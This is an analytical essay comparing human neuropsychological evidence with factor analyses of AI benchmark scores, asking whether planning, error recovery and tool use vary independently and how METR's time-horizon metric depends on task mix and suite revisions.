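*The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) mentions an accountant who kept an IQ above 130 after frontal lobe surgery but took hours over simple tasks and could no longer do his job properly. An architect described in *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* had average or better scores on a wide range of tests but could no longer produce designs. Newstead and colleagues searched for all the literature on patients who test well but cope badly in daily life, and found only 28 relevant documents. Seven were case studies, six of them from before 2000, and several recent articles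 mostly cited one another. The cases show that the dissociation can happen, but not how often.

In studies of larger groups of patients, researchers measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and check whether its loss explains the patients' other difficulties. Roca, Manes and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, report that in their earlier studies this loss entirely explained why patients with frontal damage did poorly on card sorting and two other standard tests. It didn't explain those patients' difficulties with multitasking, according to *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis*. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, describe the same contrast between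 standard tests and a more realistic task.

Together, the multiple sclerosis study and Shallice and Burgess's study come close to showing a double dissociation between intelligence and multitasking. The 36 patients with multiple sclerosis had lower fluid intelligence than healthy people and did worse at card sorting, but showed no clear deficit in multitasking. Shallice and Burgess's three patients had normal intelligence and severe trouble with multitasking. The comparison is loose because the studies used different tests, and a small deficit could easily go undetected in a group of 36.

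Studies disagree about whether fluid intelligence explains performance on the standard tests. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* found that frontal patients did worse than healthy people on two executive tests even after adjustment for fluid intelligence. Still, these studies more convincingly distinguish general ability from the ability to organise several open-ended tasks than from the ability to change a failed rule.

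### Noticing errors and using tools

The evidence on error recovery is thin. In card sorting, the experimenter announces every error, so the test shows whether someone changes course after a known mistake but not whether they would have noticed it themselves. *Brenda Milner* describes a drawing test that gives a hint about whether patients notice their own errors. Patients had five minutes to invent as many designs as they could without depicting anything recognisable. Those with right frontal damage produced few designs, often drew recognisable objects such as stick people, and tended to repeat themselves. They may have failed to notice that they were breaking the rule, or noticed and carried on anyway.

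The obvious human evidence on tool use concerns physical tools, and handling these has little in common with an AI agent's work with commands and their output. Some people with brain damage have apraxia, which means they can no longer use familiar objects correctly, although they have the strength and sensation to do so. This shows that skill with objects can be lost selectively.

METR's human participants are a closer comparison. In the recordings mentioned earlier, Kwa and colleagues saw people spend more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a particular kind of network connection. Contractors working on issues from METR's own code often didn't know the tools it used. For example, they had to find out what DVC, a program for managing data, was. These were skilled professionals, so people can evidently be generally competent without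 knowing every tool.

None of these studies measured planning, error recovery and tool use in the same people, so nobody can fill in a table like the one above for these three skills.

### Why do the scores correlate at all?

A general factor summarizes correlations, and quite different mechanisms can produce it. One possibility is a common cause. If some people's brains process everything faster, they will tend to do better on every test. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed* argues in its title that the factor shared by executive functions reflects only how quickly people take in information.

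The tests may instead require overlapping processes. If the mind had 100 independent processes and each test score were the sum of a random 50 of them, two tests would share about 25 processes, and their scores would correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Every pair of tests would correlate positively, and factor analysis would find a general factor even though no process contributed to every test. Process overlap theory, which *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* applies to executive functions, is a more realistic version. It holds that many kinds of tests require the same executive processes, so someone who is weak in one of these processes will do worse on many tests, however strong their other abilities are. This resembles the earlier case in which skills multiply and the weakest one limits the result.

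A third explanation is that abilities support one another as a child develops. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier, and a larger vocabulary and better reading both help with written arithmetic problems. Abilities that were independent at first could then become correlated without any common cause.

Correlations among adults can't easily distinguish these three explanations, but the explanations predict different results from interventions. If the abilities share a common process, speeding it up should improve all of them. If they draw on overlapping processes, training one process should improve only the tests that use it. If they support one another, a gain in one should spread slowly to the others. Injuries that impair some abilities and spare others are evidence against a single ability explaining everything, but all three explanations can allow for abilities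 specific to particular tasks.

The claim that these skills don't reliably vary independently in people is therefore only partly right. Among healthy adults, the executive functions behind planning and error recovery correlate moderately, so a general score is informative but leaves out a good deal. The claim is wrong for at least some people with brain injuries, who lose the ability to organise their work but keep their intelligence. It also seems wrong for specialised training. Someone can learn a new program in a week without getting better at planning, and METR's contractors have general skill but lack knowledge of a particular tool. However, the evidence on training is mostly indirect, and it gives little indication of whether practice in planning also improves error recovery.

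### Does human time describe people?

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a LessWrong post, raises a related objection to the scale itself. It argues that a good measure of agency should help describe how people differ, since people are the only clear example we have of capable agents. Its author can't see how to express the unusual productivity of Isaac Newton or James Watt as a time horizon. Time also doesn't seem to measure the difficulty of their kind of work. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to get through the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard.

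One commenter on the post replies that a measure may suit AI models without suiting people. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, limits much of human thought and is closely related to intelligence. Aliens with vastly larger working memories might still differ from one another in working memory, but this would hardly affect what they could do. The author agrees that AI minds may need other measures, but says people are still the main source of evidence about agents. Another commenter points out that METR's trend could predict future models well even if the concept behind it is unclear. The author allows for this, and mentions that Raven's Matrices, an abstract pattern test, correlates usefully with quite different abilities.

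METR's own human participants had a time horizon of about an hour and a half, which partly supports the objection. Kwa and colleagues had expected about eight hours, because someone given eight hours for a task would seem to have an eight-hour horizon. Taken literally, the lower figure would mean that o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals in early 2025.

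Only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer sets of tasks succeeded. METR attributes the failures to the pay scheme and gaps in expertise described earlier, and possibly to boredom or interruptions. These explanations are plausible. METR argues that such failures can be ignored because their causes don't apply to models, but this is only partly true. Half of o1's failures in METR's sample were also labelled as giving up too early, although o1 had no financial reason to move on to another task.

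A person's time horizon would thus depend heavily on pay, patience and the time allowed, but for most of the models in the 2025 paper, success levelled off well before they reached their computing limits. Comparing the two figures directly is misleading because the same calculation measures somewhat different things in people and in models.

The objection is weaker against human time as a scale for tasks. METR needs to know only that a four-hour task usually demands more than a one-hour task, which it can know without a sensible way to rank Newton and Watt. But the time a task takes people depends on how much each of its demands slows them down, and the same demands may affect an agent quite differently. One issue from METR's own code required simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and none of about 30 runs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5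 Sonnet and o1 succeeded. Overall, the models' results fitted the contractors' times reasonably well. But the contractors were often slow because they lacked knowledge of the tools, which the models had. The models' difficulty seemed to be with the wider context of the code.

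## Do these skills come apart in AI models?

Scores on different tests are more strongly correlated across AI models than across people. A model that beats another on graduate-level science questions will usually also beat it at programming and at office work with tools. This pattern supports a single score such as the time horizon less than it seems to, because the comparisons mix models from different years, many of them closely related, and that alone can make separate skills look like one.

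### How much one dimension explains

Researchers apply factor analysis to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes two early studies. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models and found three factors, for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Comprehension was the largest, accounting for 33% of the variation that the tests shared. It correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a single factor that accounted for about 66% of all the variation in scores.

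Later studies mostly agree with Ilić and Gignac. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve benchmarks using July 2026 data from a public leaderboard. Four of these stand in for paid or agentic work, such as completing jobs in a command line. Zhu counted each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration, and 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

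| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Variation explained by the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% of common variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 | 66% of total |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% of total |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of total |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% of total |

The last two studies took their scores from the same leaderboard, so they are not independent confirmations.

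The number of factors depends partly on the rule for keeping them. Zhu mentions a study in which Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors from 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu used a stricter rule, parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than would be expected from a table of random numbers of the same size. The first component in Zhu's data accounted for as much variation as 9.5 of the 12 tests, while random numbers would rarely exceed 1.8. The second accounted for as much as 0.9 of a test, below the limit of about 1.6 for keeping it.

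That rule was very unlikely to keep a second factor here. The first component explained 9.5 tests' worth of variation, which left only 2.5 for the other eleven, and the second would have needed nearly two thirds of that to be kept. The result shows that one dimension dominates, but it is weak evidence on whether a smaller second one exists.

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes a single dimension as its starting point. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks, using a formula much like the one for the time horizon:

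expected score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. No model needs a score on every benchmark. Suppose one model has a score only on an easy benchmark and another only on a hard one. A third model's scores on both show how much harder the second benchmark is, so the first two models can be placed on the same scale. An early version covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

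Evidence for a single dimension of capability comes from Epoch AI, which reports that the benchmark scores its index predicts from a model's capability are close to the model's actual scores. It also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. The gap should be wider if mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities in these models.

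### How shared progress creates correlation

Newer models are usually better than older ones at nearly everything, so two skills can correlate strongly across all models even if they are uncorrelated among models released at the same time. In the invented example below, each cell gives a model's planning score, then its tool use score. Each row has four models, and no model appears in more than one row.

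| Release year | First model | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10, 10 | 10, 30 | 30, 10 | 30, 30 |
| 2025 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 40 | 60, 60 |
| 2026 | 70, 70 | 70, 90 | 90, 70 | 90, 90 |

Across all twelve models, planning and tool-use scores have a correlation of 0.86, and a single component explains 93% of their variation. Within each year, however, the correlation is zero. Of the two weaker planners, one is weak with tools and the other strong, and the same is true of the two stronger planners. Someone choosing between the second and third models of 2026 would therefore still want both scores.

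Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. The models with METR time horizons run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. If a benchmark covers only recent models, as Fiction.liveBench does, its ranking can differ more from the ranking by time horizon.

One remedy is to predict each model's scores from its release date, subtract the predictions and analyse what is left. In the invented example, subtracting each year's average would reduce the correlation to zero. In real data, much of the correlation remains. When Krakauer did this, the average correlation between benchmarks fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the confidence interval for the change runs from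 a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3. With only one configuration per model, the share fell more, by 24.1 points from 90.2%.

So release date doesn't explain all of the correlation, but the rest isn't necessarily due to a general ability. A company may release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one will be better at most things. Kearns adjusted for size instead of date in an older set of models, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu adjusted for both date and computing power in the 58 configurations whose computing power was known, and the first factor's share was no lower than with date alone. Zhu attributes this to overlap between the two measures, since later models are also larger.

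Subtracting the trend can also remove too much. If a real general ability improved every year, the adjustment would remove that improvement along with any coincidence. Zhu accepts this and treats the result only as a description of what benchmarks measure beyond a model's date.

### Models with the same parents

Factor analysis works best when test-takers are independent of one another, and AI models are not. Companies build new versions from old ones, train small models on the output of large ones, and use much of the same internet text. Zhu's 96 configurations include the same model at different reasoning settings, which is a little like testing one person on several days and counting each day as a new person.

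Suppose one company derives ten models from a parent that is good at both planning and tool use, and another derives ten from a parent that is bad at both. The two skills will have a strong positive correlation across the twenty models. If the first parent had been good only at planning and the second only at tool use, the correlation would be strongly negative. The twenty models provide little more evidence than their two parents do, so either correlation could easily be an accident.

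Similarities within model families can therefore create a false second dimension as well as a false general one. This matters for Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the best-known attempt to find out what general capability leaves unexplained. The analysis covered benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and used scores from similar models to fill in missing ones. The first component explained about half of the variation, much less than in the studies above, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied and included video and computer use.

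A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it did better than their general capability would predict at simulated office work (The Agent Company), operating a computer (OSWorld and OSUniverse) and running a factory in the game Factorio. They did worse than predicted at understanding video and solving the hardest FrontierMath problems. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five models with the highest scores were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

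This is evidence that skill at long work with tools can vary separately from skill at mathematics and vision. It doesn't separate planning, error recovery and tool use, because each of the agentic benchmarks requires all three. It also doesn't show that being good at agentic work makes a model worse at mathematics, since the component may only reflect what two companies chose to work on.

Epoch AI uses the result to contrast two explanations of the general dimension. In the "deep" explanation, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" explanation, models have many unrelated abilities that each take separate work to improve, but developers improve them all because customers want them and developers can afford the work. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The Claude pattern slightly favours the contingent explanation,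 because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks heavy spending on specialised training data is better evidence for that explanation, but not conclusive, because such training might generalise well.

If the deep explanation is right, training a model to recover from errors should also improve its planning. But it might not if the contingent explanation is right, no matter how strongly the two skills correlate across today's models.

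### Looking for smaller dimensions

Krakauer looked for specialisation by subtracting the first component from the scores of his 19 models and correlating the remainders between benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He interprets this as groups of specialised abilities that the general factor hides, but the subtraction would produce about the same average without any specialisation. The first component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so each model's five remainders add up to about zero, and a high remainder on one benchmark must be offset by lower ones on others. If the remainders added up to exactly zero and were equally variable, their average correlation would be −0.25.

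The pattern among the ten correlations could still reflect two separate skills. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, correlated with scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores on a test of school arithmetic correlated with scores on a test of short programs. Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. The second pair may instead just be easier. Strong models score near the maximum on easy tests, so those tests mainly separate weak models, while hard tests mainly separate strong ones. Two easy tests can therefore correlate without measuring the same skill.

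Krakauer also reports that the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among seven from the middle of 2024, and 64% among four later ones. The decline would fit a once general ability having split into separate skills in reasoning models, but he says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even in random numbers.

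Zhu looked for smaller dimensions by testing whether they help with prediction. He hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. For the four benchmarks of paid or agentic work, the average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. The gain was too consistent to be chance, and a similar gain appeared for the other eight benchmarks. However, the gain appeared with linear methods, which fitted best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees.

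Even a reliable gain wouldn't prove that models have several abilities, because part of it might come from giving less weight to noisy benchmarks. When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors after adjusting for date, all four work benchmarks loaded on the same factor, which still correlated strongly with the other two. On this evidence, agentic work is at most partly distinct from answering questions.

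A benchmark score also combines skills before anyone analyses it. If every agentic benchmark requires planning, recovery and tool use together, their scores will correlate, and factor analysis will find one dimension whether or not the three skills are separate. The same thing happens with human test scores when different tests draw on overlapping processes.

### Scoring tasks by the abilities they demand

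Another approach is to choose the abilities first. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for rating how much a question demands of, for example, logical reasoning, understanding of other minds or knowledge of a particular field. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ratings. They then measured each tested model's ability on a scale by how its success rate fell as that demand rose.

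In the paper's example, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability is higher than the average demand (2.25 against 1.25), but the model should fail because the question requires 4 on the second ability and the model has only 2. This is the case described earlier in which skills multiply.

Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 15 models. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while scores for reasoning, for learning and abstraction, and for understanding other people were higher in models trained to reason at length before answering. This implies that a small reasoning model can score higher than a large ordinary one on logic but lower on facts. This pattern is better evidence of separate abilities than a second component is, because the two groups of scores depend on different developer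 choices. But the 15 models, which include GPT-4o and o1, are old and come from only three families. None of the 18 scales measures planning, error recovery or tool use.

The ADeLe Team, which includes several of the same researchers and is named after their test, argues that factor analysis suits people better than AI. Factors describe differences between models, so an ability that every model has or lacks can't appear as a factor. If no model in 2023 could recover from an error, a study of 2023 models would have found no error-recovery factor. The structure of human abilities changes little over time, but each generation of models may have a different one. The team thinks that this, together with narrow sets of benchmarks, explains why different studies find one, two or three factors.

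The team also claims that many dimensions of difficulty predict success better than one. Its volume scale represents roughly how long a question would take a person, much as METR's human time does. The team reports that volume was highly predictive, but that adding the other scales improved predictions substantially. A predictor using all the scales could usually identify which questions a given model would get right. Given a random success and a random failure on tasks it had not seen, the predictor assigns a higher probability of success to the task the model got right 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model.

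That result concerns tasks more than models. Tasks can be hard for many reasons even if models differ in only one way. For example, a hurdle race is harder if the hurdles are higher or closer together, but the same runner might win every version. To show that models have separate abilities, we need two models whose ranking reverses when the demands of the task change.

### Pairs of models that change places

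Wang and Li's study of simulated household robots, described earlier, provides such pairs. All 15 models ran in the same harness, which rules out differences in software as an explanation. The models attempted 399 episodes at a tabletop and 189 in homes with several rooms, where the agent also had to move around to find things. The table gives success rates for two pairs.

| Model | Tabletop | Several rooms |
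|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.7% | 42.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 43.6% | 57.1% |

DeepSeek-V4 Pro beat GPT-5.4 by 26 points at the tabletop and lost to it by 18.5 in the larger homes. The ranking of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 also reversed between the two settings, with gaps of 19.1 and 14.8 points. Gaps this large are hard to attribute to chance, though the larger homes include only 27 different scenes, each used seven times. They are also hard to explain by a single ability, because the more able model should then win in both settings. But neither setting isolates a single skill, so we can't tell from the success rates which skill made the difference.

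Wang and Li's separate measures come closer to measuring individual skills. In the tabletop setting, GLM-5.2 was better than Claude Opus 4.7 at issuing valid commands, which is one part of tool use. The robot could carry out 95.4% of GLM-5.2's actions and 89.2% of Opus 4.7's. But Opus 4.7 was better at recovery, recovering from 57.4% of disturbances against 46.7% for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek-V4 Pro also issued valid actions more often than Opus 4.7 (94.0%) and repeated earlier ones less often (19.0% against 24.4%), but it recovered from only 49.8% of disturbances.

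This evidence is weaker than it looks. The study's recovery rates barely differ from its overall success rates, so they may not measure a distinct skill. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, and some of those will swap order between measures by chance. The difference in valid actions between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7 also nearly disappeared in the larger homes, where their rates were 97.1% and 96.9% respectively.

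The correlation between skills in this study also depends on which models are included. Calculated from the published tabletop figures, the correlation between valid actions and recovery is about 0.75 across all 15 models, but about 0.46 among the eight that Wang and Li list as closed-source, which were also the eight most successful. The other seven did badly at nearly everything, which raises the first figure. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only eight models, and the narrow range of their scores for valid actions tends to lower it.

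### What METR's data could show

Nguyen and Fithian do not test the assumption that one ability for each model and one difficulty for each task are enough to describe performance. Any pair of models whose ranking reverses from one skill to another is a problem for that assumption.

In their item response version, the assumption means that a task's difficulty lowers every model's logit by the same amount. The difference between two models' logits on the same task therefore depends only on their abilities. If one model has twice the other's odds of success on one task, it must have twice the odds on every task. DeepSeek-V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 break this rule in the robot study, and METR's results may contain pairs that do the same.

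Nguyen and Fithian's method allows a model to do better or worse than expected on a particular task, but treats each departure as unrelated to the others. If an agent did surprisingly well on every task that needed awkward tools, the method wouldn't identify this pattern as a second skill.

A direct test would give each model a second ability, let tasks differ in how much they draw on it, and check whether this predicts results on held-out tasks better than a single ability does. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison on planning questions and found that two skills multiplied together predicted results better than one. METR's data cover 26 models and 228 tasks, but many of the results would fit any number of abilities, because old models fail nearly all the long tasks and new ones pass nearly all the short ones. Failing to find a second ability would therefore be weak evidence that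 there is only one. If a second ability did appear, researchers would still have to work out what it was, and it might be knowledge of cybersecurity rather than planning or tool use.

Without the assumption, the time horizon still summarises how well a model does on METR's suite. But a longer horizon no longer implies that a model is the better choice for a particular task, or that it is better at each of planning, error recovery and tool use.

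### Models and people compared

In people, the first component of a set of mental tests typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in scores, according to Krakauer. In the studies of AI models above, it explains about 50% to 90%. Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks is also well above the correlations of 0.25 to 0.48 between people's scores on executive tasks in the test battery described earlier. On these figures, models' abilities look considerably more unified than people's.

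Much of this difference probably comes from how researchers test the two groups. A benchmark score usually averages many questions, while unreliable tasks and groups of similar people tend to lower the human correlations. A fairer human comparison for models released over several years would be a group aged 4 to 24, in which vocabulary, running speed and shoe size would all be correlated. Adjusting for release date lowers the first component's share among models to between 60% and 77%, closer to the human range. Those figures come from different methods, and one is based on only 19 models.

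There are no good correlations to compare for planning, error recovery and tool use themselves. The best evidence that the skills are separate comes from individual cases, such as the patients with frontal lobe injuries and the models that did better than another model in one setting and worse in a different one. The patients are better evidence about the effects of an intervention, because an injury changed them, whereas two models differ in many ways from the start.

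Researchers can copy a model, which gives them a better test of whether these skills are separate than psychologists have with people. They could train one copy only to recover from errors and another only to use new tools, then test both copies and the original on planning, error recovery and tool use. The copies would have the same original model, date and harness, so general progress could not explain a gain in one skill without the others.

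## How much does the time horizon depend on the mix of tasks?

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 8 hours on programming tasks and 30 minutes on desktop tasks, which involve using ordinary office programs with a mouse. Its success rate falls equally steeply with task length on both kinds, with a slope of 0.6 in METR's formula. If a suite includes both kinds, the model's single time horizon depends on how many tasks of each kind the suite contains.

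Let *w* be the share of programming tasks at every task length. The pooled success curve is a weighted average of the two separate curves:

*p*(*t*) = *w* σ(0.6 (log₂ 480 − log₂ *t*)) + (1 − *w*) σ(0.6 (log₂ 30 − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the human time in minutes, 480 and 30 are the separate horizons, and σ turns a logit into a probability. The pooled horizon is the value of *t* at which *p*(*t*) is 50%.

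| Share of programming tasks | Pooled 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8 hours |
| 80% | about 5.1 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours |
| 20% | about 47 minutes |
| 0% | 30 minutes |

The model passes 77% of two-hour programming tasks and 23% of two-hour desktop tasks. With equal shares of each, the average is 50%, which gives a time horizon of two hours. That figure describes the model poorly on either kind of task. Raising the share of programming tasks from 20% to 80% makes the same model's horizon more than six times as long.

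The share of each task type may also differ between short and long tasks. If half of the tasks under an hour were desktop tasks but every longer one was a programming task, the success rate would not fall to 50% until tasks took 8 hours. The time horizon therefore depends more on the mix of tasks near the length where a model starts to fail than on the mix in the whole suite.

The mix also depends on how tasks are weighted. Nguyen and Fithian compare three ways of weighting METR's results. A family of 16 similar tasks counts 16 times as much as a single-task family if all tasks have equal weight, the same if all families have equal weight, and four times as much under METR's compromise. Each weighting represents a different collection of work, so none is correct for every purpose.

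### When the mix affects growth

If both horizons in the example double in the same period, the pooled horizon doubles too, whatever the mix of tasks. But if the programming horizon doubles every 4 months and the desktop horizon every 12, then after a year the programming horizon has grown from 8 to 64 hours and the desktop horizon from 30 to 60 minutes.

| Share of programming tasks | Pooled horizon at the start | A year later | Doubling time |
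|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.1 hours | 37 hours | 4.2 months |
| 50% | 2 hours | 8 hours | 6 months |
| 20% | 47 minutes | 103 minutes | 10.6 months |

The horizon's growth rate depends less on the mix of tasks than the horizon itself does, but only if models improve at similar rates on different kinds of work.

### Horizons for other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, examined this using nine existing benchmarks. For benchmarks with published results for individual tasks or groups of tasks, METR estimated both a horizon and a slope. For those with only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. When METR tried this shortcut on its own suite, the horizons were usually within 25% of those from the full method.

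| Kind of task | 50% horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition mathematics and programming | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or using websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | Calculated by a different method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

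METR's software suite was therefore not unusual among tests of programming and reasoning. Time horizons on computer-use tasks were much shorter but did not grow much more slowly, and METR estimated that they were about two years behind those on the programming and reasoning tests.

Adding a small share of computer-use tasks to a set of software tasks could noticeably lower a model's time horizon. For example, a model might have a horizon of 100 minutes on software and 2 minutes on visual computer use. If computer use made up 20% of the tasks at every length, the model's horizon on the combined tasks would be about 59 minutes. If it made up half, the horizon would be about 14 minutes.

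To separate the skills, we need to know what causes the gap. In OSWorld, a test of operating a computer from screenshots, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined. This is a failure of tool use that command-line tasks can't reveal. It may not explain the poor results on WebArena, where models could read a structured description of each web page instead of a picture. Still, a suite with many visual tasks gives more weight to accurate clicking than METR's suite, which gives more weight to using a command line.

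The human times in the study are rough. For OSWorld, METR used the lengths of demonstrations. One researcher timed himself on a set of mathematics problems. For problems in the style of AIME, an American mathematics competition, he estimated how people should divide three hours among 15 questions. METR warns that any single result is noisy. It also notes that people may build benchmarks mostly in areas where they expect progress soon, which would make fast growth look more widespread than it is. Comparing a benchmark with paid work raises further problems. Naam, for example, puts the gap between METR-style estimates and OpenAI's internal results at 33-fold.

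### When longer tasks are barely harder

A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for models. METR therefore set a minimum slope of 0.25 and left out any benchmark on which more than half of the models fell below it. Doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by only 28% at that slope, compared with 82% at a slope of 0.6.

The video benchmarks failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but that figure would mostly reflect how poorly video length measures difficulty. A person can skip through an hour-long video to find an answer, so its length is also a poor estimate of the time a person needs.

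METR checked whether irrelevant footage explained the result by running GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant parts of the video. The success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling in the length of the relevant footage, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that questions about long videos take about as many steps to answer as questions about short ones. In the earlier model of a task as a chain of steps, both kinds of question would then have about the same number of chances to fail.

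SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, had a similar problem. A job's price didn't significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded, even though higher-priced jobs presumably take longer. METR couldn't explain the result, and the jobs seem similar to those in other software benchmarks.

The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026), in which workers rated language models' responses to tasks from many occupations. A response counted as a success if it scored at least 7 for quality. When a task took ten times as long, the log-odds of success fell by only 0.27. At that rate, a model that succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 43% of ten-hour tasks. With METR's typical slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, it would succeed on about 12%.

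A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so the slope is about 0.08 in METR's units, far below METR's minimum. One could still calculate a time horizon with a slope this shallow, but small differences in success rate would change it enormously. Raising a success rate from 50% to 55% would multiply the horizon by about 5.5, compared with about 1.3 with a slope of 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about one second.

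Pooling different occupations could partly explain such a shallow slope. In the opening example, the slope is 0.6 for each kind of task but only about 0.43 for the pooled curve where it crosses 50%. Longer tasks might be harder within every occupation even if length predicts little about success when occupations are pooled. But pooling alone could hardly reduce a slope of 0.6 to 0.08, because the horizons for different occupations would have to span far more than a millionfold range. More plausibly, the longer tasks tended to come from occupations in which models did well, or length matters less for these tasks. The researchers also measured success by workers' judgments of quality, whereas most of METR's tasks require an agent to produce something that passes a program's check.

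### How METR's own suite has changed

METR's January 2026 revision of its task suite is a direct test of how much task choice matters. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in Time Horizon 1.1. It also changed 53 tasks, of which 27 had new definitions, 13 had new human times and 13 had both. The removals and changes mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring and tasks that were easy to cheat on. Only 102 tasks, less than half of the new suite, were therefore unchanged.

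METR recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. The table shows some of the changes.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
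| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most of these changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the original estimates. But the revision shortened old models' horizons and lengthened new models', which widened the gap between them. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the original suite and 59 times on the new one. Comparing models on the same suite avoids many problems, but the choice of suite can still favour one model over another.

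METR also switched its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It ran several models on both sets of tasks with both programs to separate the effects of the two changes. The table shows the results for three of these models.

| Model | Original tasks, Vivaria | Original tasks, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
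|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

When tested with the Inspect software, o3's time horizon was about half again as long on the new task suite as on the original, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed. The new tasks may suit o3's strengths, though random variation between runs could account for some of the difference. Using Vivaria instead of Inspect made little difference on the new suite, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria on the original tasks. METR suggests that the Vivaria harness brought out slightly better performance.

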